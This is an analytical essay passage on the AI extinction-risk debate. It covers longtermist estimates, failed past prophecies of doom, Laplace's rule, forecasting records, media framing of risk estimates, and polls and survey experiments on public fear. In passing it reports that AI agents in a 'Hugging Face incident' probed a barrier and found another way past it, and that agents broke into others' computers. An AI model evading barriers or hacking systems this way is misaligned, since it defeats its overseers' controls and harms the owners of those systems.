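Bostrom and other philosophers who stress the long-term future often rest their case on people who don't yet exist. Humanity could last for millions of years, so they count extinction as the loss of trillions of future lives as well as everyone alive. By one of Bostrom's estimates, lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. Shulman and Thornley think this argument would justify too much. They say a government that accepted it would have to impose extreme sacrifices on the living for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would vote that government out.

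The philosopher David Thorstad argues that such estimates are badly inflated. Suppose every century carries the same chance of extinction. If that chance is 1%, humanity can expect to last about 100 more centuries, so removing this century's risk gains 1% of 100 centuries, or one century of human life. If the chance is 10%, humanity can expect only about ten more centuries, and removing this century's risk gains 10% of that, which is also one century. The greater danger doesn't make prevention more valuable, because it also leaves less of a future to protect. Thorstad finds other errors that push the estimates up, such as treating protection for one century as though it lasted for all of them, and assuming that the population will grow to fill the available space.

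Defenders of the vast estimates of the loss have to believe that the danger is high now and will later become very low. Some believe this because they expect that a superintelligence, if people manage to align it, will protect them from nearly every other danger. They may be right, but their argument then depends on a further prediction about a machine that nobody has built.

The strength of Thorstad's objections depends on the size of the risk. If the risk is one in a billion, there are too few people alive today to justify expensive action, so anyone defending it has to count trillions of future people, and Thorstad disputes that step. If the risk is one in a hundred, a measure that removes a tenth of it saves 8 million expected lives among people already born, and his objections don't affect that figure.

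### How sure can a sceptic be?

Most of these objections are strong against the claim that any chance of catastrophe is enough to justify attention, but they are weak against someone who can support a figure of about 1%. Kaplan puts extermination by AI in the same class as aliens landing tomorrow, so repeating how many people would die gives him no reason to change his mind. Hubinger puts the chance at more than 10%, so he does not need Price's principle.

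Price raises a question that applies to Kaplan, which is whether people who dismiss the risk have realistically estimated the chance that they are mistaken. Suppose a sceptic is 99% sure that her argument against an AI catastrophe is sound, and accepts that if it is unsound, the risk is 1%. Then her overall estimate can't be lower than one in 10,000, which is 80,000 expected lives in the table. To get down to one in a billion, she would have to be wrong about such arguments only once in ten million times.

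The calculation also needs a second number, the risk if the sceptic is wrong, and that number needs its own evidence. This requirement answers her objection that the same argument works for any fear, since anyone might be mistaken about astrology too. There is no evidence for the mugger's magical powers, but there is some for the danger from AI, since capabilities have risen quickly and agents have already done things their makers tried to prevent. Getting from that evidence to a figure of 1% is still a matter of judgment.

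Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe between about one in 10,000 and one in 300 has reason to reject both the *Nature* editorial and most calls for a halt. At those odds, research is clearly worth funding, and inexpensive safeguards are too over most of the range. Jones's huge budgets are not justified, nor is a long delay if AI would save many lives. A critic who puts the chance even lower needs positive grounds for confidence, and critics most often cite the many earlier predictions of doom that failed.

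## Do past failed predictions of doom count against this one?

People have predicted the end of civilisation many times, and so far they have been wrong. Critics conclude that the latest prediction, about AI, deserves little belief. But they disagree about why the earlier predictions failed, and what we can infer about AI from those failures depends heavily on the reason.

The bluntest version comes from James A. Lewis of CSIS, a Washington think tank, who calls AI "the latest in a series of panics" and says that every earlier one was unfounded. The New Republic announced an age of famine in 1964, for example, and an age of obesity followed. In the early 1970s writers said that the planet couldn't sustain 4 billion people, and it now has more than 8 billion. Yet Lewis also says that nuclear war posed a real existential threat, so by his own account one of the great fears of the last century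 was justified. He also mocks a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions, because Covid killed 7 million in three years. But that figure covers only the deaths that governments officially attributed to the virus. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the pundit was closer than Lewis allows.

Ben Landau-Taylor's essay in Palladium is more careful. He finds no widespread fear of a technological apocalypse before the First World War. Victorian intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public took almost no notice. After 1918 people feared that new weapons would destroy civilisation. Later they feared nuclear blasts, fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, global warming and now AI. Landau-Taylor sees the same mistake each time. Careful thinkers show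 that a disaster is possible in principle, and popularisers then drop the caveats and say it will happen within a decade or two. After twenty or thirty years people lose interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument.

A New York Times essay of September 2026, summarised by the Romanian news channel Antena 3, treats climate change, Covid and AI as successive panics. It argues that people who warn of catastrophe assume a rising trend will continue and forget that others will respond. Covid infections grew exponentially in early 2020, but precautions slowed them, and only a third of Americans had caught the virus when mass vaccination began that December. An earlier essay in the same newspaper, *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* (2024), describes a similar wave of fear in the 1920s, but warns that the resemblance doesn't make today's fears baseless.

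Lewis's argument works only if the old warnings were false. The 2026 essay allows that some were true and that people acted on them, which is a reason to expect that we will survive this time but also to take new warnings seriously.

### Why frightening stories spread

If most warnings are false, something other than evidence must make them popular. Thierer (2013), in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, described public fears about children's safety online, privacy and cybersecurity as "technopanics", or outbreaks of illogical fear. He preferred education and gradual adaptation to preventive regulation. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, extended the term to AI and called 2023 and 2024 "banner years" for such panics.

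One definition of technopanics is "intense public, political, and academic responses" to new media or technologies. But an intense response can be the right one. A critic who calls the fear of AI a technopanic has to show that it exceeds the evidence, which is the point in dispute. Adam Thierer uses alarming language himself. In a post on his blog, *Articles by Adam Thierer*, he calls the existential risk from powerful AI hypothetical but describes authoritarian government control over computation as "a very real existential risk".

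In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, the philosophers Agar and Vilaça (2025) offer a more useful test, which is whether a worry has an intrinsic cause, meaning new evidence about the danger, or an extrinsic one, meaning anything else. The television series *The Last of Us*, in which a fungus nearly wipes out humanity, made people more worried about fungi without giving them any evidence. A study that found the fungus infecting mice would have been a good reason to worry more. Agar and Vilaça accept that a hostile superintelligence is possible, but think it attracts too much worry because it makes such a good story. Conservationists find that the public cares far more about Siberian tigers than about the endangered sandy blind mole-rat, and Skynet, the computer that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, has the same kind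 of appeal as the tiger.

The public response to Coxon was probably due partly to things other than what he said, since senior researchers had given similar warnings before him. According to Fortune (2026), hardly anyone was tracking public opposition to data centres when Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. By the time Coxon posted, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. People who already resented the industry may have been readier to believe the worst of it, but their worries about electricity rates are not evidence about the risk of extinction.

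Agar and Vilaça don't estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is, so they can't show that people worry about it too much. They show only that some of the worry has the wrong cause. They also concede that a film can bring public concern closer to the right level, as *The Day After Tomorrow* may have done for climate change, even though no climate scientist takes its sudden ice age seriously. Pinker adds that people judge how likely something is by how easily they can picture it. But a familiar story can also make a danger easier to dismiss. Kaplan treats the fear of extermination by AI as a product of films, which would be harder to do if there were no films about it.

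### Famine, software, ozone and the bomb

Ecologists' warning about overpopulation is the best example of one that was simply wrong. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. There were terrible famines, but nothing on that scale, and food production grew faster than the population. Ehrlich's warning deserves little credit for that growth, because farmers in Asia were already planting the new high-yield wheat and rice when his book appeared.

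The economist Julian Simon challenged Ehrlich to a bet in 1980. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. Simon would pay the difference if the metals cost more in 1990 after inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if they cost less. All five became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576. The bet is weaker evidence against the pessimists than the famine that didn't happen, although people often cite it as proof that they were wrong. Economists who later reran the bet over every ten-year period since 1900 found that Ehrlich would have won more often than not.

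The year 2000 computer bug is harder to classify. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and experts feared that on 1 January 2000 these programs would read "00" as 1900 and fail, causing failures in banks, power stations and even missile systems. Governments and companies spent about $100 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong. Pinker considers the episode a delusion, since countries and small businesses that had hardly prepared also had few problems. The US Senate's final report concluded that the repairs had averted a crisis, but had cost perhaps 30% more than necessary. The experience of the unprepared countries doesn't prove that the repairs were unnecessary, because many of them used software that suppliers elsewhere had already fixed, but it does make the wildest scenarios look far-fetched.

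Ozone depletion was a real danger that people averted. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the layer of the atmosphere that blocks ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase the gases down. A simulation led by NASA scientists found that, without the treaty, two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065. Industry replaced the gases because scientists raised the alarm and governments acted on it, though Landau-Taylor lists the replacement among the problems that "the normal operation of industry" solved. The warning helped prevent the disaster, so it shouldn't be counted as a failed prediction of doom.

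Nuclear war remains a danger, though Landau-Taylor makes a fair case that activists overstated its effects. Fallout spreads too unevenly to sterilise the planet, and smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 cleared from the upper atmosphere faster than the models behind nuclear winter predicted. He still thinks a nuclear war could kill a hundred million people. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided on his own judgment that it was a false alarm.

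A New York Times editorial, "Humanity Has Avoided Apocalypse Before", cites the control of nuclear weapons as a sign that people can restrain dangerous technology. Mudd questions this argument in *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*. Some of the restraint was real, such as the treaties that cut the arsenals, but luck may partly explain why there has been no nuclear war since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Even if the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in every year since then, the world would have had a 46% chance of reaching 2026 without one.

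Some failed predictions also came partly true. In 1932 the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. European civilisation survived the bombing, but the war killed about 7% of Europe's people, which Landau-Taylor points out was roughly the toll of the Thirty Years' War. The record is therefore somewhat reassuring about existential risks but much less so about global catastrophes, several of which happened in the twentieth century.

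### Would anyone be left to record a correct forecast?

If a prediction of human extinction had come true, no one would be left to record it. Anyone who looks back at such predictions will find that they all failed, whether the danger was tiny or people were extremely lucky. Milan Ćirković, an astronomer who studies this effect, therefore considers it an error to feel safe merely because no such disaster has happened in the last million years.

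But survival is some evidence. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad because all fifty expert marksmen miss. He could not have observed his own death, but he would be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. Philosophers still argue about how far this reasoning applies to humanity. The objection also applies only to extinction. Survivors would have recorded a disaster that killed half the world's population, and no such record exists. If technologies capable of killing everyone were common, history should contain more disasters that came close.

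### Which prophecies belong on the list?

The number of past failures depends on which predictions count as similar. The Common Reader's *Not with a Whimper but with a Bang* mentions that Botticelli expected the world to end in 1504 and Martin Luther by 1600. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 such dates. Breakthrough Journal's *After Revelatory Environmentalism* compares missed ecological deadlines with those of the Millerites, American Christians who expected Christ to return in the 1840s. It quotes the critic Frank Kermode's remark that apocalypse "can be disconfirmed without being discredited."

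The comparison helps explain how believers behave when a date passes, but it is little help in estimating the probability of a physical event. Luther relied on scripture, and he didn't expect humanity to vanish, since a Last Judgment needs people to judge. According to Torres (2026), in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, virtually everyone in the West believed for most of its history that humanity was indestructible. So most of the 200 dates are not failed predictions of extinction, and a list of only such predictions may hardly go back further than Landau-Taylor's, which begins in 1918.

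Defenders of the warnings can be just as selective if they count only dangers that scientists identified through a specific, measurable mechanism, such as ozone depletion and global warming. That list has a much better record, and early climate forecasts got the temperature about right decades ahead, according to the New York Times essay. But hardly any of those scientists predicted the end of humanity, so neither list contains a tested forecast of the kind at issue.

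### What a hundred failures can prove

Even if everyone accepted a critic's list of failed predictions of doom, the run of failures would rule out less than it seems to. If each forecast independently had a 1% chance of coming true, there would be a 37% chance that the first hundred all failed.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating a probability from such a run. It assumes that every forecast has the same unknown chance *p* of coming true, and that before any results are in, every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance that the next forecast comes true is the average of the remaining values of *p*, weighted by how well each explains the failures:

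∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. Twenty failed forecasts give a 1/22 chance, or 4.5%, that the next one is right. A hundred give about 1%, and the 200 dates on Wikipedia give 0.5%. If each of Landau-Taylor's eight earlier fears counts as one failure, the chance is 10%, the same as the figure in the headlines about Hubinger.

That doesn't support Hubinger, because the rule's assumptions fit this subject badly. Before the first forecast has failed, the rule puts the chance of doom at 50%, which is absurd for a random prophecy. It also treats famine, nuclear war and AI as repeated trials of the same process, although a wheat harvest in India has no bearing on whether developers can control an AI. Fallout and nuclear winter aren't even separate trials, since one war would have tested both. And after a hundred failures, the rule implies about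 a 50% chance that at least one of the next hundred forecasts will come true, which would mean that publishing more forecasts makes catastrophe more likely.

These numbers show only that the record of failed predictions can't support the conclusion that critics like Lewis draw from it. By Laplace's rule, it would take nearly 10,000 failures to bring the chance down to one in 10,000. A sceptic can reasonably start from a much lower figure than the rule does, but most of her confidence then comes from that starting figure rather than from the failures.

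The failed predictions matter to anyone who believes in the danger mainly because distinguished people are alarmed. Distinguished people were also alarmed in 1932 and 1968, and such alarm is too common to be strong evidence. The failures matter much less to someone who has examined how AI might cause a catastrophe and found the reasoning sound. Landau-Taylor reaches a similar conclusion, asking readers to insist on an argument with no missing steps.

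### Who has been right about AI so far?

A better test of the people in this dispute is what they have said about AI itself. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, recalls interviewing Bostrom's circle just over a decade ago, when their ideas were on the fringe. He was fascinated but didn't believe them. Our survival since then proves little, because Bostrom's circle was warning about superintelligence, which nobody has built yet. But Landau-Taylor reasonably complains that careful warners never have to admit a mistake. Yudkowsky, for example, refuses to give dates. After readers criticised it, *AI 2027* added a note at the top explaining that 2027 was only the most likely year for advanced AI, and that its authors' median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2032.

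Critics often cite GPT-2 as a false alarm. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model but withheld the full version, fearing people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. The press called it too dangerous to release. OpenAI released the full version that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse, and the model looks weak today. The alarm was about misuse by people rather than extinction. It was premature, but fraudsters have since used stronger models in these ways.

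Both AI enthusiasts and people who warn about AI have also predicted advances too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Musk said in 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than people in under five years. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years. The United States now has more radiologists than ever, and The New Republic reports that Hinton has since allowed another 10 or 15 years for his prediction to come true.

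Sceptics have been poor at predicting what language models would be able to do. In January 2022 LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. GPT-4 could explain this about a year later. In early 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get As on five of six of his exams before 2029, and by March GPT-4 had earned its first A. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters, the less worried group, put the chance at 2.3%, while the AI experts put it at 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

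The New York Times essay proposes a pattern that fits most of these cases. Forecasts of rapid progress did well in domains with fixed rules, such as programming and mathematics, and badly where AI faced bureaucracy, physical constraints and politics. The essay cites Amodei's warning in 2025 that unemployment could reach 20% within a few years, and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner's suggestion that AI could bring 30% economic growth this decade. American unemployment is low and growth is below 2%, so neither forecast looks good, though the deadlines haven't passed.

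On this evidence, people who warn of AI catastrophe deserve some trust when they say that AI systems will become very capable, and less when they say how fast this will change the world. The essay's writer expects the same obstacles to slow a disaster. That is reasonable for disasters that would need factories and power stations. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because computer networks also run on fixed rules, and AI agents have already broken into some.

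### Is AI a different kind of case?

Earlier technologies also drew warnings from the people who developed them, which weakens the reply defenders sometimes give, that the old record doesn't apply because AI's own builders are issuing the warnings. Schliesser (2026), in *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, points out that many people who worked on nuclear technology had similar fears. Leo Szilard, who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, urged the United States to build the bomb, then petitioned against using it on Japan. He also popularised the idea of a cobalt bomb that would poison the whole Earth, which Landau-Taylor considers physically unrealistic. Szilard understood the weapon as well as anyone and was still wrong about the end of the world. In 1974 molecular biologists paused some of their own gene-splicing experiments, and the epidemics they feared never came.

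Builders know things that outsiders don't, such as how their systems behave in unpublished tests. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball disputes that this makes them the best judges of the danger, and Szilard's example supports him. Predicting a catastrophe also requires knowing how governments, armies and markets would react, and AI researchers have no special expertise in that.

In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others calculated that the reaction would lose energy too fast to spread, and the physicists went ahead with the bomb. AI researchers have no established theory with which to do the same calculation for a superintelligence, so their warnings are harder to confirm or dismiss than Teller's.

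Defenders argue more convincingly that AI differs from past hazards because it can act for itself. A warhead stays in its silo until somebody launches it. Viruses come closer, since they spread unaided and evolve around vaccines, but the mutations behind that evolution are random. An AI agent can examine a barrier and try another way past it, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did. Manufacturers lobbied against limits on chlorofluorocarbons, but the gases themselves could not adapt to get around the Montreal Protocol. If AI systems came to pursue aims that nobody intended, governments might not be able to fix the problem once and move on, as they largely did with ozone.

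## How do the news media frame AI risk, and what does that do to their audience?

Few people will read METR's report on the Hugging Face incident or watch an AI agent look for a way past a barrier. Most learn about the danger from headlines, broadcasts and shared posts, so journalists strongly influence whether it seems close, remote or silly. Some critics accuse the press of spreading panic about AI, and others of laughing off a real threat.

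### What a frame does

The standard definition of framing comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman, who wrote in 1993 that to frame a subject is to select some aspects of it and make them more prominent, in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, explanation of its cause, moral judgement or remedy. What a reporter leaves out also matters, because readers seldom notice that a fact is missing if they have never heard it.

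Two reporters could get every fact about the Hugging Face incident right and still present different causes and remedies. One might write that rogue AI agents escaped and attacked a company. In that version, the machines are the cause, and the obvious remedy is to stop building them. The other might write that OpenAI lost track of a risky test and its software broke into someone else's computers. Then the cause is a careless company, and the remedy is better security and perhaps a lawsuit.

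Entman illustrated the effect with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the first programme was described as saving 200 people, 72% preferred it to a gamble, but only 22% did when it was described as resulting in 400 deaths. Likewise, a 10% chance that AI kills everyone is also a 90% chance that it doesn't, and the choice of wording affects how the number feels. Editors would naturally lead with the first version, since nobody describes a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing as 90% safe.

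Headlines and pictures partly frame a story before the reader reaches the first sentence. In 2023, the Malaysian newspaper The Star ran a Reuters report on a poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI *could* threaten civilisation. Its headline, *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say*, left out the "could". The paper illustrated the report with a ten-year-old photograph, unrelated to any danger from AI, of a woman in Berlin with text across her face. Reporters also frame a story by choosing whom to quote and whether to explain where a probability came from.

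### How much of the coverage is about catastrophe?

Researchers can use content analysis to measure whether catastrophe dominates AI news. They choose a set of outlets and a period, collect the articles on a subject and sort them by written rules. Usually two people sort some of the same articles separately, to check that different people applying the rules get the same results.

Older studies of AI news coverage don't show a press preoccupied with catastrophe. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz (2017) had online workers rate thirty years of New York Times paragraphs about AI, which were consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, although worry about losing control of AI had grown in the later years. Ching-Hua Chuan and colleagues (2019) coded articles published in five large American newspapers between 2009 and 2018 and found that they mentioned benefits more often than risks but described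 the risks more specifically. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018), at the Reuters Institute in Oxford, examined 760 British articles and found that nearly 60% were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements.

All three studies predate ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite Roe and Perkins's later study of British headlines for the claim that alarmist coverage often takes up existential themes. But "often" is not a measured share of that coverage, and none of these studies covers September 2026, when extinction was surely a larger part of AI news than in 2018.

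Even an up-to-date count of articles could mislead, because it would give a product announcement that few people read the same weight as Coxon's thread, which has 169 million views. If only one AI story in twenty were about extinction, but that story was shared far more than the rest, readers could reasonably feel that they heard about little else.

Scholars who work on AI tend to think that extreme stories dominate. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 such scholars in the summer of 2020. The scholars described a public conversation that swings between AI as a "silver bullet" for the world's problems and AI as a menace, either a superintelligence that takes over or a threat to people's livelihoods and safety. All of them thought this unhelpful, and almost all blamed hype from the media, science fiction writers or big technology companies.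 They said there were too few stories about what people might want from AI in everyday life, which attract less attention and advertising. But Chubb and colleagues point out that they studied the scholars' beliefs about these stories, not the stories themselves. Some of the scholars' impressions come from films, and they don't establish how often newspapers write about extinction.

### Three reports of one estimate

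How critically the press treated Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% depended a good deal on the format. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reprinted a Reuters report on a new poll. The report gave the figure in a single sentence of background, attributing it to an Anthropic scientist without explaining how he had arrived at it or quoting anyone who disputed it. This is understandable in an article about a poll, but readers who keep seeing a number as background soon take it for an established fact.

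Newsnight's source, Hinton, was far more eminent, but the presenter replied with astonishment and gave viewers no hint of what another expert might have said. The Guardian published a longer analysis on the same day. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post, the newspaper's technology editor asked how seriously people should take the warnings. He consulted Stuart Russell and a former British defence secretary, Des Browne, but also sceptics such as Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who called Terminator scenarios a large distraction from real issues.

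Editors put the 10% estimate in headlines in several ways without vouching for it. CBS News attributed it to a researcher, the L.A. Times turned it into a question, and the Irish Times began with "If". All three approaches are honest, and CBS's is the most informative because readers learn whose estimate it is. Readers who only glance at the page will probably remember the 10% in each case.

### Whose word counts

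Philip Ball, writing in Prospect, finds it odd that a junior researcher's resignation set off such a panic, given that Bostrom, Stephen Hawking and others had issued the same warning for years. He is dismayed that so few journalists looked into where the claims came from. He says they assumed that the people who make a technology must know best. Ball thinks the real reply to Coxon and Hubinger should address the framing, not the probabilities. In his view, the industry has cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions most people can't understand, and those who predict doom proclaim the technology's power just as its promoters do.

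Ball is right that journalists should have asked Hubinger how he got to 10%. They would have learned that it was a personal judgment and could have told readers so. But criticizing the framing doesn't show that the chance of extinction is much lower than 10%, and Ball needs separate reasons to think so. If the chance really were 10%, it would be the most important fact in the story, however much the myth of genius had helped the industry.

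Bender, the linguist whom Ball quotes, wants journalists to draw on many kinds of expertise to counter the power of technology companies. The Oxford study offers some support for her complaint. It found that about a third of the sources in British AI coverage came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities. The expertise a story needs also depends on the claim. Someone who trains models can say whether they follow instructions, but a virologist knows more about whether an engineered disease could reach everyone. Her complaint fits some of the prominent voices of September less well, such as Russell, who is a professor at Berkeley, and Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely.

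Newspapers also published sceptics. Newport had a column in the New York Times, and the Los Angeles Times and the Korea Times both published articles against the panic. But these were opinion pieces, while the 10% figure often appeared in news reports, so someone who read only the news could easily see the figure without the objections to it.

Other critics think the press is too ready to dismiss the danger. Singal, in *Will AI Kill You?*, takes Newport's column as his example. Newport had argued that AI leaders talk in apocalyptic terms because people in the rationalist movement, a community that grew up around Yudkowsky, always talk about AI that way, not because the leaders have seen evidence that others haven't. He contrasted them with calmer voices such as the Chinese government and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

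Singal calls this the "Weirdo Argument". He admits that the movement is strange, including its polyamory and sex parties, but says this has no bearing on whether its warnings are true. He also thinks it is silly to treat Huang as impartial, since hardly anyone has more reason to oppose a panic. Singal discloses that he donates to effective altruism, a related movement, and knows some of the people involved.

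Newport has a point about evidence. If a man would have predicted disaster whatever the laboratories built, his prediction isn't evidence about what they did build. But this is only a reason to disregard his testimony, and doesn't make the July hacks any less worrying. It also doesn't apply to someone like Hinton, who became alarmed late in his career.

### From "moderate risk" to terror

Coverage of one poll shows how much a headline can add to its figures. Public First, a London research firm, questioned 2,064 American adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. The newspaper rounded the combined 63% up to "about two-thirds".

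The Express Tribune's headline is accurate. *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, from the progressive site Common Dreams, replaces seeing a risk with fearing it. *Politico*, from the Russian daily Kommersant, says 63% believe in the likelihood of an "AI apocalypse". Landymore (2026) went furthest, in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. "Terrified" fits the poll poorly, since the most common of the three answers was "moderate" and only 37% picked either of the stronger ones. *Poll* (2026), from the conservative outlet Blaze Media, warned readers that widespread belief in a danger doesn't make it real.

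CBS News published two versions of its own poll that month. *Will AI harm humans?*, dated 18 September, reported that most Americans "worry" that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and its headline stressed that they want to slow development but not stop it. Salvanto's video version, *Most Americans think AI will harm humans, CBS News polling shows*, used "think" instead, but a parent can worry that a teenage driver will crash without thinking it will happen. Similarly, respondents in the Reuters report in The Straits Times worried that companies had not done enough to prevent "serious harm to society", which the headline turned into "disaster".

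### What frightening headlines did in an experiment

Critics of the coverage fear that talk of future catastrophe draws attention or resources away from harms that AI causes now, a claim known as the distraction hypothesis. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in all to test the part of this claim that concerns public opinion.

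Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. Participants were randomly assigned to read headlines about existential risks, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, or to read no headlines at all. Each of the first three groups read five headlines with their opening lines. To keep the tone the same across these groups, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times.

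Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how great their impact would be. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all 69 were false, three or four would still pass the usual statistical test by luck, so the researchers also calculated adjusted *p*-values, which correct for this. A small adjusted *p* means luck is an unlikely explanation. The table gives the effect of the existential headlines compared with no headlines.

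| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
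| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The frightening headlines made AI seem slightly more capable of catastrophe. Ratings rose by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, about a sixteenth of the range. Ratings of immediate harms mostly rose a little or stayed the same, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms.

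The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms, which just misses the conventional threshold for statistical significance after correction. The third study, which was larger, did not reproduce this drop. Its results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large distraction effect is unlikely, though the study could have missed a very small one.

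In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. More surprisingly, they expected the two kinds of harm to have about the same impact. Taken literally, this would make human extinction about as serious as biased software and lost jobs. The ten-point scale may be too short to show how much worse extinction would be, or people may not really picture extinction when they rate it.

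### What one exposure can't show

Participants saw the headlines once and answered questions in the same survey, so the experiment can't show whether the effect fades within days or builds up in people who see such headlines every day for a month. By 2024 most participants had probably already come across the idea that AI might destroy humanity, and those prone to be alarmed by it may already have been. In that case, the experiment measures the effect of five additional headlines, which may be smaller than the effect of the ones people saw first.

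The headlines also lacked much of what gives real coverage its force, such as the sight of Hinton's face, a presenter's shock, or a worried friend forwarding the article. Their uniform style made the comparison fair but removed the differences between cautious and sensational newspapers.

Ratings are also a weak test of whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from other dangers, because a person can rate every danger highly. Attention is limited, though, and an evening bulletin has room for only a few stories. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September after three weeks of extinction news, asked people which of two dangers concerned them more. People using AI to harm humanity was the greater concern for 52%, and AI agents acting on their own for 33%. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding, although the question didn't mention bias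 or lost jobs.

Finally, Hoes and Gilardi's participants were members of the public. An editor or a legislator with a crowded agenda might respond quite differently.

### What people mean when they agree

Polls seem to show great alarm about AI. YouGov (2025) surveyed Americans for Yahoo before the events of 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) discusses a poll by the magazine The Argument. Komsomolskaya Pravda (2026) reported on a Russian survey by the research company Russian Field and the magazine Naked Science.

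| Poll | Dates | Sample | Question | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | May 2023 | US adults | Could AI threaten civilisation? | 61% believe so | The Star |
| YouGov for Yahoo | 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely | SmarterArticles |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 US registered voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely | Jain |
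| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity? | 63% at least moderate | The Express Tribune |
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September 2026 | US adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Russian Field | 3–6 November 2026 | 1,800 Russian adults | Are fears that AI may slip out of human control justified or exaggerated? | 59% justified, 31% exaggerated | Komsomolskaya Pravda |

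The table paraphrases the poll questions, and small differences in their wording matter. YouGov's October poll and The Argument's poll, taken about seven months apart, both asked what was likely, but The Argument's figure was about half of YouGov's. "Extinct" is more definite than "destroy", and voters differ somewhat from adults in general. Quinnipiac's figure is the highest in the table, but it counts anyone with some concern that future systems "could potentially" threaten survival, and a person who puts the risk at one in 1,000 could honestly say yes to that.

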